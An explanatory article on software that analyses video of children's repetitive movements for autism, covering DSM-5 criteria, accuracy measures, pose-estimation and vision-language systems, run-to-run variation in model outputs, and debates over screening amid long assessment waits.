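# Automated video analysis of autism-related behaviour: consent, clinical validity and misclassification

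## Repetitive behaviour, autism diagnosis and how accuracy is measured

Automated video analysis of autism-related behaviour uses computer vision, software that extracts information from images, to study how a child moves and reacts on film. Autism is a developmental condition that clinicians diagnose from a person's behaviour and history, as no blood test or scan can identify it. Much of the software detects hand flapping, body rocking, spinning and similar repeated movements, which suit video analysis because they are visible and rhythmic. Some systems only mark where these movements occur in a video, while others also estimate whether the child is autistic. How well the movements support that estimate depends on the role of repetitive behaviour in an autism diagnosis and on what researchers measured when they reported that a system is accurate.

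### What repetitive behaviour includes

Restricted and repetitive behaviour is one of the two groups of features that define autism in DSM-5, the fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, and the other concerns social communication. The CDC, the US public health agency, lists four types of restricted and repetitive behaviour, with examples from the manual. The first is repetitive movement, speech or use of objects, such as flapping the hands, echoing other people's phrases or lining up toys. The second is insistence on sameness, such as extreme distress at a small change or a need to eat the same food every day. The third is unusually intense or narrow interests. The fourth is unusual responses to sensory input, such as apparent indifference to pain or a fascination with lights.

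The software mostly targets stereotypical motor movements, which are repeated, rhythmic movements with no obvious purpose to an observer. Many autistic people, however, call their own repetitive behaviour stimming and describe it as a way of regulating themselves. *Stereotypies in autism* (Goldman and Greene, 2013) presents clips from play sessions that show how varied the movements are. One child keeps circling a table and does not respond to distraction. Another spins around a spot on the floor and then stamps. A third makes a self-hugging movement at age four and still makes it at nine. The movements the paper catalogues include grimacing, head nodding, pacing, twirling an object and staring at the fingers from the corner of the eyes.

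Other repetitive behaviour is much harder to film. Grossi, Caminada and colleagues (2021), in *Patterns of Restricted and Repetitive Behaviors in Autism Spectrum Disorders*, had care staff wear body cameras for three months and collected 780 patterns from 67 autistic children and adolescents, nearly all of whom had moderate to profound intellectual disability. Each person had between one and 33 patterns. Some were flapping and rocking, but others were rituals such as always putting a glass in the same place, which an observer can recognise only after seeing the child do it on several occasions.

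### The diagnostic criteria

For a diagnosis under DSM-5, a child must have persistent difficulties in all three areas of social communication: back-and-forth interaction, nonverbal communication such as gesture and eye contact, and relationships. The child must also show at least two of the four types of repetitive behaviour. The remaining conditions, reproduced in Indiana University's *Diagnostic Criteria for Autism Spectrum Disorder*, are that the signs date from early development, that they cause clinically significant impairment, and that intellectual disability or general developmental delay does not explain them better.

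A diagnosis therefore requires some form of restricted and repetitive behaviour, but such behaviour is never sufficient on its own. A child who cannot bear a change of route to school and reacts strongly to certain textures can meet the repetitive half of the criteria without any stereotypical movement. Constant hand-flapping does not meet it if the child shows none of the other three types. The manual also lets clinicians count behaviour present "currently or by history", so a child who rocked at two and stopped at four may still meet a criterion even though new video would not show the rocking.

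Clinicians add a severity level based on how much support the person needs. A proposal in the American Psychiatric Association's *View and Comment on Recently Proposed Changes to DSM-5-TR* would make clear that they should rate social communication and repetitive behaviour separately. A count of movements could inform only the rating for repetitive behaviour, and only in part, because a person may repeat a movement often without needing support for it.

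### How clinicians reach a diagnosis

According to the CDC, clinicians usually diagnose autism based on what parents or caregivers report about the child's development and what a professional observes. The agency advises against basing a diagnosis on any single tool.

One widely used observation tool is the second edition of the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS-2), a standardised session in which a trained examiner observes and scores a child's behaviour. According to Grossi and colleagues, it has five modules for different ages and language levels. The scores fall into two domains, social affect and restricted and repetitive behaviour, and the examiner converts them into a severity score of up to 10 that takes age and language into account.

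Clinicians then use the ADOS-2 score as part of a wider judgement. In *What interests young autistic children?*, Jacques, Courchesne and colleagues (2018) studied children from a Montreal hospital where a multidisciplinary team had diagnosed each autistic child on the basis of a comprehensive assessment, using the DSM criteria and the team's best clinical estimate. All of the autistic children also scored above the ADOS cut-offs. When researchers measure software's accuracy against such a diagnosis, the diagnosis is their reference standard.

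A video of a few minutes captures only part of what a clinician would observe and none of the child's history. It cannot show when a behaviour began, whether it occurs in other settings or how far it interferes with the child's life. The behaviour may also not appear in the video at all. The Transmitter's *Toddlers with autism show few symptoms during brief exams* describes a study in which Gabrielsen and colleagues recorded two 10-minute videos of each of 42 children aged 15 to 33 months during full diagnostic assessments. Fourteen were autistic, 14 had a language delay and 14 were controls. Two autism experts who did not know the diagnoses reviewed the recordings. Gabrielsen said in an interview, *Pediatric Office Visits May Miss Autism Diagnosis*, that on average 89% of the autistic toddlers' behaviour was typical. Brigham Young University (BYU) reported that the experts failed to refer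 39% of the autistic children based on the brief observation alone. That percentage is imprecise because only 14 of the children were autistic, but the experts had advantages over a doctor in a clinic, such as being able to rewind.

Observation outside a clinic can work well when a specialist does it. Westman Andersson, Miniscalco and colleagues (2013), in *Autism in Toddlers*, had an education specialist watch 40 children aged two to four in their preschools and score the areas that the ADOS covers, without the test materials. Examiners who did not know the results then gave the ADOS in a clinic. The two assessments showed excellent agreement and differed significantly only on how children spontaneously drew another person's attention to something. However, all 40 children were already under assessment for suspected autism, and the specialist scored social behaviour as well as movement.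 The result supports observation in everyday places more than it supports the use of short clips.

### How common the movements are

Melo, Ruano and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence and determinants of motor stereotypies in autism spectrum disorder*, reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 51.8% of autistic people showed stereotypical motor movements, with estimates ranging from 21.9% to 97.5%. Younger age, lower IQ and more severe autism were associated with more of these movements. Many of the studies used small convenience samples and had differing inclusion criteria.

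The measured prevalence of stereotypies also depends on how they are observed. *Description of Motor Stereotypies in Adolescents and Adults With Autistic Spectrum Disorder* used a rating scale and found them in 86.5% of a sample of 90. Ratings can draw on months of acquaintance with a person, while a recording captures only what happens on camera. In 15 minutes of play video, Goldman and Greene saw stereotypies in 70.6% of autistic preschool children with a nonverbal IQ below 80 and in 63.6% of those with a higher IQ. A movement detector would therefore have had no stereotypies to detect in the videos of around a third of the children.

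Non-autistic children also flap and rock. These movements often appear in the first year of life, increase up to age three and decline after four, according to *Delineating Repetitive Behavior Profiles across the Lifespan in Fragile X Syndrome*. Grossi and colleagues cite estimates that 20% to 70% of typically developing children show simple stereotypies, such as rocking or tapping, and that 3% to 4% show complex ones, which they say include repetitive hand flapping. When Harris, Mahone and Singer followed 100 typically developing children with motor stereotypies for an average of 6.8 years, the movements continued in 94%.

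Stereotypy distinguishes autistic children from their peers less clearly at age two, when early detection would be most useful, than at three or four. In 10-minute recordings of 30 autistic and 30 typically developing children, *Stereotypy in young children with autism and typically developing children* found only somewhat more stereotypy in the autistic children at two, but substantially more at three and four.

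It is also easier to distinguish autistic children from typical children than from children with other conditions. Stereotypies occur in intellectual disability and Rett syndrome, and body rocking is common in young children with visual impairments (*A Systematic Review of the Literature on Parenting of Young Children with Visual Impairments*). In *Motor stereotypies in children with autism and other developmental disorders*, Goldman, Wang and colleagues (2009) scored videos of 129 autistic children and 148 children with other developmental disorders without knowing their diagnoses. More of the autistic children had stereotypies, but low nonverbal IQ was also independently associated with them. The researchers concluded that some of the movements were "highly suggestive, but not pathognomonic, of autism", meaning that none proves a child is autistic. Unusual gazing at fingers and objects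 came closest because it occurred almost only in autistic children, but it was rare.

### Finding a movement, measuring it and classifying a child

Research on this software often fails to separate three tasks. Finding a movement means deciding whether a stretch of video shows, for example, hand flapping, and produces a movement label. Measuring means counting the episodes and timing them. Classifying means deciding whether the child is, or may be, autistic, and produces a child label.

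In the Montreal study, Jacques and colleagues filmed 49 autistic and 43 typical children for about half an hour each in a room full of toys and other objects. Two students who did not know the children's diagnoses coded the videos by hand for 48 kinds of repetitive behaviour. They agreed 86% of the time on which behaviour had occurred and 82% of the time on when it started and stopped, to within five seconds. Neither had to say whether a child was autistic. By contrast, in *The Potential of Accelerating Early Detection of Autism through Content Analysis*, Fusaro, Daniels and colleagues (2014) set out to detect autism from 100 public YouTube videos of children, 45 of whom had a self-reported diagnosis.

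Detecting repetitive behaviour is easily confused with diagnosing autism. In *Computer vision in autism spectrum disorder research*, de Belen, Bednarz and colleagues (2020) reviewed 94 studies, and their table of work on stereotyped behaviours lists programs that detect self-stimulatory movement in YouTube clips beside programs that monitor attention for diagnosis. Each task needs its own reference standard. Researchers can check whether software detected a flap by using an annotator's label, but they can check a diagnostic result only against a clinical assessment of the child.

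The purpose of a label given to a child also matters. Luo, Yin and Dai (2026), in *Early Detection Methods for Autism Spectrum Disorder*, separate screening, risk stratification, diagnostic assistance and diagnosis. Screening checks a whole population, often with a parent questionnaire, and children who screen positive go on to an assessment. Risk stratification sorts children by how likely they are to be autistic. Diagnostic assistance gives a clinician one more piece of evidence about a child already under assessment. Diagnosis is the conclusion of that assessment and has to address every criterion, including early onset and impairment. The review rates the evidence for video-based movement analysis as preliminary and favours tools that clinicians supervise over tools that diagnose on their own.

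### Measures of accuracy

An invented example can help define the usual measures of accuracy. Suppose full clinical assessments find that 20 of 100 children are autistic, and a video system then flags 24 of the 100.

| | Autistic | Not autistic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Suppose a system screens 100 children, 20 of whom have the condition, and flags 24, 16 of them correctly. Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 72 of 80, or 90%. Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flagged children who are true cases, here 16 of 24, or 67%. It falls as the condition becomes rarer in the group tested. A parent whose child has been flagged needs this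 figure, which can be far lower than the other two. Some papers also report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.73 in this example.

Plain accuracy, the share of all children whom the system labels correctly, is 88%. That sounds better than it is, because a system that flagged nobody would still score 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. In the example the system flags 24% of children and the clinicians diagnose 20%. If the two were unrelated, they would agree on a positive in 0.24 × 0.20 = 4.8% of cases and on a negative in 0.76 × 0.80 = 60.8%, which makes 65.6% in all. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

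(0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656) = 0.65

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The system that flags nobody scores 0. Researchers also use kappa to compare two human annotators, without treating either one's labels as the truth. The agreement rates from the Montreal study are plain percentages, not corrected for chance.

Most systems give each child a score and flag those who score above a cut-off chosen by the developers. A lower cut-off might catch 18 of the 20 autistic children but also flag 20 of the other 80, so sensitivity rises to 90% and specificity drops to 75%. The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on the choice of cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen autistic child scores higher than a randomly chosen non-autistic child. The example contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs, and if the autistic child has the higher score in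 1,440 of them, the AUC is 0.90. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0. A system with a high AUC can still use a poor cut-off.

All of these measures can also be applied to movement labels, with stretches of video in place of children, so a paper can report 95% sensitivity without testing diagnosis at all. In the Montreal data, Jacques and colleagues saw hand flapping in 45.1% of the autistic children and 4.7% of the typical ones. Software that found every flap in those recordings and flagged each child who flapped would therefore have a specificity of 95% but a sensitivity of 45% for autism. Counting episodes of every kind of repetitive behaviour would also separate the groups poorly. The autistic children averaged 54.8 episodes and the typical children 40.8, with so much overlap that the standard conversion from the reported effect size gives an AUC of about 0.63.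 Total duration does a little better, at about 0.69. Both conversions assume normally distributed data, which these were not, so the AUCs are rough guides.

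## How software turns a video of a child into a label

A video is a series of still images, or frames, and each frame is a grid of coloured dots stored as numbers. A phone records about 30 frames a second, so a ten-second clip of a child flapping their hands contains about 300 frames and hundreds of millions of numbers. Software that labels the clip has to discard nearly all of these numbers and keep whatever distinguishes flapping from waving, clapping or camera shake.

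Researchers have used three main methods to label videos of children. Some locate the child's joints and pass the coordinates to a program that classifies sequences. Others train a neural network to find patterns across both space and time in skeletons or pixels. More recently, several groups have given the video to a general-purpose AI model along with written instructions.

### Locating the joints

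Pose estimation software locates a person's joints in each frame and represents the person as a moving skeleton. OpenPose, a widely used program, uses a neural network to map where each body part probably is and which parts belong to the same person. It processes each frame separately, reducing the video to a short list of coordinates per frame.

*Activity Recognition with Moving Cameras and Few Training Examples* (Washington, Kline and colleagues, 2021) compared pose estimation with optical flow, which estimates how far each part of the image has moved since the previous frame. On home videos of children banging their heads, optical flow picked up a toy on the table, the child's chair and the movement of the camera. Pose estimation worked better with an unsteady camera, but the skeletons became erratic when one part of the body hid another, which happened often. The researchers therefore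 kept only the points on the head. Their detector reached a mean F1 score of 91% after training on few clips, 27 of which showed head banging. No child appeared in both the training and the test data. The researchers called the task "easy" once they had isolated the head, and expected flapping and spinning to need more work.

Hidden joints are still a problem for newer programs. In *PRISM*, a study of how to measure repetitive movement, MBaye, Kinger and Goodwin (2026) checked how many joints two pose programs found in 1,404 episodes of flapping and rocking. They did the same for 36,930 skeleton clips from ASDMotion, a detector of stereotypical movements. They counted a joint only if it was located with a confidence of at least 0.5. In the median episode, one program found 73.8% of the joints and the other 64.2%, while the median for the ASDMotion clips was 51.4%. A classifier may therefore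 have to work without many of the joints. The figures do not rank the three sources, which use different confidence scales, or measure accuracy, because a program can confidently put an elbow in the wrong place.

A skeleton also omits anything its points do not describe. The common 17-point version ends at the wrists, so two children whose arms move identically produce the same coordinates even if one of them is also flicking their fingers. Estimating those 17 points more accurately would not capture the flicking. When several people are in shot, the software also has to match each skeleton to the right person. *Emotion Recognition from Skeleton Data* (2025) describes a system that did this for groups of autistic children by matching skeletons according to the distance between them.

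### Classifying a sequence of coordinates

In *The Classification of Abnormal Hand Movement to Aid in Autism Detection*, Lakkapragada, Kline and colleagues (2022) describe an early detector of hand flapping that turns coordinates into a label. They used the Self-Stimulatory Behaviour Dataset (SSBD), which lists 75 YouTube videos and the times at which children flap their hands, bang their heads or spin. They cut the flapping into clips a few seconds long and took control clips from other parts of the same videos. The abstract reports 100 clips of each kind, but the methods section reports 50, which is consistent with the 20 clips in each test set.

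A Google program called MediaPipe then located 21 points on each hand. Each point has a horizontal position, a vertical position and an estimated distance from the camera, so two hands give 2 × 21 × 3 = 126 numbers per frame. The researchers fed the numbers from the first 90 frames, in order, into a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which updates an internal memory at every step so that its final output depends on the whole sequence. A last layer turned that output into a number between 0 and 1, treated as the probability that the clip shows flapping. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring this number as close as possible to the annotators' labels.

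The best version used MobileNetV2, an image-recognition network small enough for a phone, to extract features from the pixels. It reached an F1 score of 84%, with 90% precision and 80% recall. The four versions that used hand coordinates instead, which the researchers favoured for privacy because they leave out the face, had F1 scores between 64% and 68%. A program that labelled every clip as flapping would score about the same, since half the clips showed flapping. Accuracy is a fairer measure here, and the coordinate versions reached 66% to 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

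The coordinate versions seem to have relied on more than movement. When MediaPipe could not find a hand, it recorded zeros. When the researchers replaced these zeros with estimated positions, accuracy often fell. They suspected that the failure to find a hand was itself a clue to flapping, perhaps because fast hands blur. A network that learns this clue may also report flapping when a hand is out of focus or behind a toy.

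Washington and colleagues kept each child's clips together, but Lakkapragada and colleagues do not report doing so, so pieces of one bout of flapping could have ended up in both the training and the test data. Lakkapragada and colleagues also warn that the detector may mistake other hand movements for flapping, because its training data had no separate labels for them. The SSBD contains no confirmation that the children are autistic, so the detector's output is only a movement label.

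### Networks that process space and time together

An LSTM receives a summary of each frame and detects movement from the order of the summaries. Other networks detect patterns in space and time together. A convolutional network slides a small grid of weights across an image, producing a high value wherever the grid meets a particular pattern, such as an edge. Later layers combine edges into shapes. If the grid also extends over several frames, it can respond to a pattern of change, such as a hand rising and falling. ASDMotion applies this kind of convolution to skeletons.

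A graph network treats each joint in the body as a node and links it to the neighbouring joints. In each round of calculation, the network updates the numbers for a joint using those of its neighbours, so after two rounds the numbers for the wrist include information from the shoulder. Many versions add attention, which means the network learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Further layers then combine the results over time into one score for the clip.

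Such a network learns whatever separates the two sets of training clips, which may not be the behaviour, such as flapping, that the developers had in mind. Aslam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CGM*, built a graph network that calculates how unpredictably each of seven upper-body points moves and gives more weight to the erratic ones. It reached a balanced accuracy of 93%, the average of 86% sensitivity and 100% specificity. The 86 clips of stereotypies came from the SSBD and an extension of it, but all 30 comparison clips showed the same two-year-old playing in a research studio.

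The perfect specificity therefore came from one child, whose clips were in both the training and the test data. The researchers acknowledge this, and tested the network on four other sessions from the same studio. It correctly left 86% of those recordings unflagged, compared with at most 35% for versions without the irregularity measure. The measure improved the results, but this test does not show how the network would classify a range of non-autistic children filmed at home.

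The design also makes it unclear whether the label describes the movement or the child. The network learned to separate stereotypies, which the researchers treat as autistic, from the play of a typically developing child. Its main training data included no typical child who flapped and no autistic child who was simply playing, so it could have learned either difference. Stereotypies were also more irregular than ordinary play, which is surprising because clinicians describe them as rhythmic. The many differences between home and studio recordings might explain this, although the researchers' own checks found no sign that recording conditions were responsible.

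### Vision-language models

A vision-language model is a general AI model that takes video and written instructions and answers in text. It converts pieces of each frame into numerical codes that it can process alongside the codes for words, then generates its answer one word fragment at a time. Because the model was trained on a very wide range of material, a developer can ask it about hand flapping without collecting any labelled clips. Developers can also train the model further for the task, as Honarmand, Azizian and colleagues (2026) did in *Fine-tuning a multimodal large language model for clinician-grade autism behavioral scoring*.

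The most direct way to use such a model is to ask it whether the child is autistic. In *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video*, Li, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tried this with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on videos of 43 children aged two to four. Caregivers had filmed each child playing freely at home for three to six minutes. Specialists had rated 12 of the videos as showing an autistic child and 31 as showing a typically developing one. Gemini flagged 86% of the autistic children, but also 38% of the others. Its overall accuracy was 69%, lower than the 72% it would have reached by flagging no one.

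The researchers concluded that the model was better at describing behaviour than at judging it. They therefore built a system in which Gemini writes down what happens in the video, a text-only model adjusts the record for the child's age, and a fixed formula produces the result.

#### The event table

In the first stage, Gemini receives the video but not the child's age, so that expectations about age cannot influence the description. Its instructions define 11 features, six social and five repetitive, and include four example videos with tables completed by an expert. Gemini then produces a table in which each row gives a start and end time, a short description, the matching feature, any relevant context and a confidence of "certain" or "possible". The table also includes typical behaviour, such as smiling back at a parent or pointing something out.

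Absences are the hardest features to record. A child who never responds to their name during a video may be unresponsive, or nobody may have called them. A missing response therefore counts only if an adult invited one, for example by calling the child's name, pointing at something or holding out a toy, and the table has to record the invitation. In the ADOS-2, an examiner similarly creates such occasions, known as presses, on purpose. The rule covers two features: impaired social reciprocity, and reduced gestures and joint attention (sharing interest in an object with another person). Gemini can record other features, such as hand flapping or unusual eye contact, whenever they appear.

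#### The age adjustment

In the second stage, a text-only model receives the table and the child's age in months, but not the video. It compares each row with a list of developmental norms. For instance, playing alone is typical until about 42 months, and echoing other people's words is part of learning to talk until about 30 months. If a behaviour is common at the child's age, the model lowers the confidence rating from "certain" to "possible" and adds a note.

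The model, which has not seen the video, cannot delete a row, raise its confidence or reclassify a feature as typical. The researchers wanted it to be able to discount observations but not remove them. It may add one row, for a lack of social interest throughout the video, and only if the table contains no sign of the child approaching or sharing something with anyone.

The instructions for this stage include an invented example of a 42-month-old boy, shortened here and shown with each feature's weight in the formula.

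| Time | What happens | Feature | Confidence | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:05–0:40 | Spins a toy car's wheels alone while his parents try to engage him | Typical: solitary play | Certain | None |
| 1:10–1:14 | Does not look when his father holds up a bear | Reduced joint attention | Certain | 1.576 |
| 2:00–2:30 | Keeps spinning the wheels and ignores a toy his mother offers | Typical: solitary play | Certain | None |
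| 3:00–3:20 | Spins the wheels and flaps his hands | Stereotyped movement | Certain | 1.838 |
| 0:05–3:20 | Stays in solitary play throughout | Limited social interest (added in the second stage) | Certain | 1.338 |

#### The score

The formula for each weight comes from a standard way of combining medical evidence:

weight = ln(sensitivity / (1 − specificity))

The fraction inside the brackets is a likelihood ratio, which compares how often the feature appears in autistic children with how often it appears in other children. For stereotyped movement, Li and colleagues assume a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 86%, so the ratio is 0.88 / 0.14, or about 6.3, and its natural logarithm is 1.838. A likelihood ratio multiplies the odds. If 20 of every 100 children in a group are autistic, the odds that any one child is autistic are 1 to 4. Seeing a feature with a ratio of 6.3 raises those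 odds to 6.3 to 4, a probability of about 61%. Taking logarithms lets the system add weights instead of multiplying ratios.

Multiplying ratios is valid only if the features are independent within each group of children. Social features tend to occur together, so the system caps their combined contribution at 1.5. It adds the repetitive features in full, on the assumption that they are close to independent. A "possible" feature contributes a quarter of its weight, and each feature counts only once however often it appears. A total below 1.5 means low risk, 1.5 to just under 1.8 means intermediate risk, and 1.8 or more means high risk. The system flags children rated intermediate or high risk.

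For the boy in the example, the two social features add up to 2.914, which the cap reduces to 1.5. The flapping adds 1.838, and the total of 3.338 puts him well inside the high-risk category.

He would have been at high risk even without the social features, because a single "certain" stereotypy, such as clear flapping, scores 1.838 and is the only feature that can pass the cut-off of 1.8 by itself. A child who shows all six social features but no repetitive behaviour scores 1.5, which is intermediate risk. Under DSM-5, repetitive behaviour alone is never enough for a diagnosis. The system is meant for children who have already screened positive on a questionnaire, and its categories are not diagnoses, but a parent who reads "high risk" may not know that one type of movement can be enough to produce that result.

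Much then depends on whether 6.3 is the right ratio. Li and colleagues say they estimated their sensitivities and specificities from published research and fixed them before the reported runs. For stereotyped movement, they cite a study in which 96–100% of autistic children and 25–63% of typically developing ones showed at least one repetitive behaviour of any kind. Those figures imply a ratio of at most 4 and a weight of at most 1.39, which would not flag a child. But the Montreal study's figures for hand flapping give a ratio of about 9.6. The correct weight evidently depends on the movement, and probably on the child's age, but the system uses the same weight for flapping, rocking and spinning.

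The formula also never subtracts points. A full calculation would subtract points for each feature that did not appear, but the researchers left this out because a child may have no occasion to show a behaviour in a few minutes of play. Typical behaviour can stop the second stage from adding the row for limited social interest, but it cannot lower the total, so a longer video can only give a child more chances to reach the cut-off.

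#### Accuracy on 43 home videos

Over three runs, the complete system had an AUC of 0.851, a sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of 95%. Its accuracy was 86%, up from 69% when Gemini classified the children directly. Much of that gain came from flagging far fewer typical children, but the system also missed more autistic ones. Three of the 12 autistic children went undetected in every run because Gemini had recorded almost nothing in their tables, which left the formula too little to work with.

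These figures are imprecise because the study included only 12 autistic children. The 95% confidence interval for the AUC in the first run was 0.72 to 1.00. The autistic children were also slightly older on average, and a formula that used only age reached an AUC of 0.706. The researchers had set the cut-offs using an earlier run on the same 43 videos, which tends to make results look better than they are. When they repeatedly chose the cut-offs on 42 videos and tested them on the one left out, sensitivity fell to between 58% and 61%, and specificity was between 91% and 95%.

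### Why the same video can get different labels

A language model normally chooses its words with some randomness. Developers can remove it by setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the most probable next fragment of text. The same request should then give the same answer, but in practice it often does not. Li and colleagues tested eight configurations of their system at temperature 0, running each three times and changing only the random seed, a number that controls any remaining random choices. Between 16% and 37% of the videos changed label across runs, depending on the configuration. In a separate test, they sent the same request to an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, five times, and its accuracy varied from 70% to 77%.

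In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines traced the problem to how servers handle requests. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service, which a researcher renting access to a commercial model cannot control. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that tiny rounding differences early in a model's reasoning can grow until they change the reasoning that follows.

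If Gemini marks a child's flapping as "possible" instead of "certain", the flapping adds 0.46 to the score instead of 1.838. For a child with no other features, that changes the label from high risk to low.

The fixed formula did not make the labels more stable, but it made the stable labels more accurate. In the complete system, eight of the 43 videos (18.6%) changed label between runs, so the result for those children depended on which run their family received. When Gemini gave the verdict directly, 16.3% of the videos changed label. The complete system labelled 32 videos (74.4%) correctly in all three runs, compared with 60.5% for Gemini alone. The number of typical children wrongly flagged in all three runs fell from nine with Gemini alone to zero with the complete system.

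The table makes an error easier to find. A clinician can go to the time given in a row, watch the child, decide whether the description is accurate, and recalculate the score without rerunning the model. An LSTM or a graph network normally outputs only a number for the clip, so a reviewer who disagrees with it has no written explanation to check.

### What a movement label leaves out

All three kinds of system can report that a child flapped, but the label alone does not describe the flapping. In the scoring system above, a "certain" stereotypy is worth 1.838 whether it lasted two seconds or most of the video. MBaye and colleagues designed PRISM to record some of the missing detail. It starts from episodes that experts have already marked, follows the person's outline through the video and uses optical flow to calculate four measures.

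Intensity is how fast the body moves relative to the torso, in body heights per second. Extent is how much the person's outline changes shape. Frequency is how many times per second the movement repeats, and rhythmicity is how regular the repetition is. PRISM calculates rhythmicity by comparing short stretches of movement across the episode. If the person keeps repeating the same sequence, the stretches form a closed loop when plotted, and a single clear loop gives a higher score. In simulations that held the other three measures constant, making the timing less regular lowered the average rhythmicity score from 0.95 to 0.51.

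The researchers applied PRISM to the 1,404 episodes of flapping and rocking, which came from six autistic people aged 12 to 20 in laboratories and classrooms. Movements with the same label can differ in speed and regularity. Two rocking episodes from the same recording of one participant had almost identical intensity, at 0.211 and 0.213 body heights per second. In one, the person rocked about 1.1 times a second with a rhythmicity of 0.59. In the other, the rate was about 0.6 times a second and the rhythmicity only 0.02. The researchers chose this pair as an illustration, so it does not show how common such differences are. They also leave open whether the differences matter clinically.

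PRISM often could not produce all four measures. It measured intensity and extent for nearly every episode, but only 715 of the 1,404 episodes had a frequency that met the researchers' quality criteria, and only 762 had a rhythmicity score. Flapping was the hardest to measure, with an acceptable frequency in 199 of 616 episodes. Many episodes were short, and the cameras recorded only four to six frames a second, too slow to capture movements that repeat more than two or three times a second. In simulated videos, frequency estimates were reliable once a clip contained at least three full repetitions.

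Vision-language models were worse than PRISM at measuring how often a movement repeats. MBaye and colleagues tested several of them on 40 simulated clips. The best, Grok 4.7, came within 20% of the true frequency in 47.5% of the clips, while PRISM did so in 85%. PRISM had an advantage because it received the figure's outline as well as the images, and the test did not include the Gemini models that Li and colleagues used.

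## Three views of what the software should be used for

Developers who can detect flapping and rocking can often use the same videos to train software that classifies the children themselves, but people disagree about whether they should. One group of researchers wants software to help find and diagnose autistic children, mainly because specialists are scarce. Another wants it to count and time movements while clinicians make the diagnoses. Autistic adults' accounts of stimming have led some people to object to both uses and argue that such analysis should not happen at all, or should happen only on terms that autistic people set.

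Researchers, parents and autistic people are overlapping groups, so these views do not divide neatly among them. *Community views of neurodiversity, models of disability and autism intervention* (2024) gathered opinions from 504 people with a connection to autism. Among them, 41 of the 100 researchers and 53 of the 162 parents and caregivers were autistic.

### Screening and diagnosis

Dennis Wall's group at Stanford University built the detectors of head banging and hand flapping described above, and Wall also worked on the attempt to detect autism in 100 YouTube videos. At Duke University, the psychologist Geraldine Dawson and the engineer Guillermo Sapiro developed an app that shows toddlers short films while the device's camera records their reactions. Tools like these could reach families who live far from a specialist or face a long wait to see one. Deng, Kosloski and colleagues (2025)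 work on software that estimates where an autistic child is looking, and argue that it could matter most to "those who lack access to a sufficient number of professionals".

In March 2026, NHS Digital counted 270,701 people in England with an open referral for suspected autism. Nearly 90% of the referrals had been open for at least 13 weeks, the limit that England's clinical guidelines body recommends. Only 3.7% of those people had received a first appointment within that limit. By June the total had reached 294,792, up 15% in a year, according to the National Autistic Society's *Autism assessment waiting times* (2026), and average waits were as long as three years in some areas.

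These totals include adults, and NHS Digital warns that the data have quality problems. But Child of the North, a research initiative, put the number of children waiting at 306% above the pre-pandemic level in 2024. The Tamar Valley Times' *NHS autism assessment waiting list grows by thousands in Devon* gives a median wait of 43 weeks for a first appointment in England and quotes an NHS spokesperson as saying that referrals had risen by 161% in four years.

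The US CDC found that autistic children who were eight in 2022 had a median age of 47 months at first known diagnosis. The median ranged from 36 months in California to 69.5 months in Laredo, Texas. This gap of almost three years is probably due more to local services than to differences between the children. Diagnosis is already getting earlier, however. At 13 of the CDC's sites, children born in 2018 were more likely to have been identified by age four than those born in 2014.

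Software would shorten waits overall only if it saved clinicians time on each assessment or safely identified children who did not need one. NHS Digital's March figures include 12,750 new referrals and 13,153 closed ones. At that rate of closure, services would need more than 20 months to clear the existing waiting list even if nobody else joined it. Screening toddlers whom nobody has referred would add children to the list, while ranking those already on it would move some forward and make others wait longer.

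Supporters can also point out that human assessments vary in quality. The Lowdown's *Stronger controls on private providers of autism and ADHD services needed* (2026) reports that an independent review in England had "strong concerns about consistency and quality" in private assessments. SocialCareToday's *National guidance needed to improve ADHD and autism care* (2026) reports that the health service ombudsman found inconsistent access and fragmented care. Software that applied the same rule to every child would be more consistent in one respect. But developers train and test it against clinicians' diagnoses, so it can consistently reproduce clinicians' errors.

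*Hear Me, See Me, Understand Me* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the researchers behind the gaze software, argues that a screening tool must recognise difficulties with social interaction as well as repetitive movement. The team therefore collected 928 clips from 569 online videos and sorted them into ten categories, including social behaviour. This approach matches the diagnostic criteria better than a flapping detector does, but the software has to recognise behaviour that is harder to define.

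### Whether an earlier diagnosis helps

The case for early screening assumes that a flagged child will be diagnosed sooner, that support will follow, and that support will work better if it starts earlier. Computing papers often treat these assumptions as settled. For example, Khan and Foroosh (2025) write in *Towards Safe Self-Stimulatory Behaviors in Autistic Children* that early diagnosis and intervention can significantly improve communication, learning and well-being.

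There is some evidence that early therapy helps. A 2010 trial led by Dawson randomly assigned 48 autistic toddlers to local services or to two years of an intensive therapy called the Early Start Denver Model. IQ scores rose by about 18 points on average with the therapy and by 7 with local services. A larger trial at three sites, published in 2019 by Sally Rogers and colleagues, had weaker results. Children who received the therapy gained more language at two of the sites but not at the third, and they showed no clear advantage in overall development or autism severity. According to *Understanding why some Autistic children use potentially harmful behaviours*, from the Australian government institute AIFS, early support can make harmful behaviours less likely to continue into adolescence and adulthood.

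Both trials tested a therapy on children already identified, and did not test whether screening every toddler leaves autistic children better off. Partly for that reason, the US Preventive Services Task Force concluded in 2016 that it had too little evidence to recommend for or against screening young children when neither their parents nor a clinician had concerns. A direct test would assign some areas to screening and others to usual practice, then compare the children several years later.

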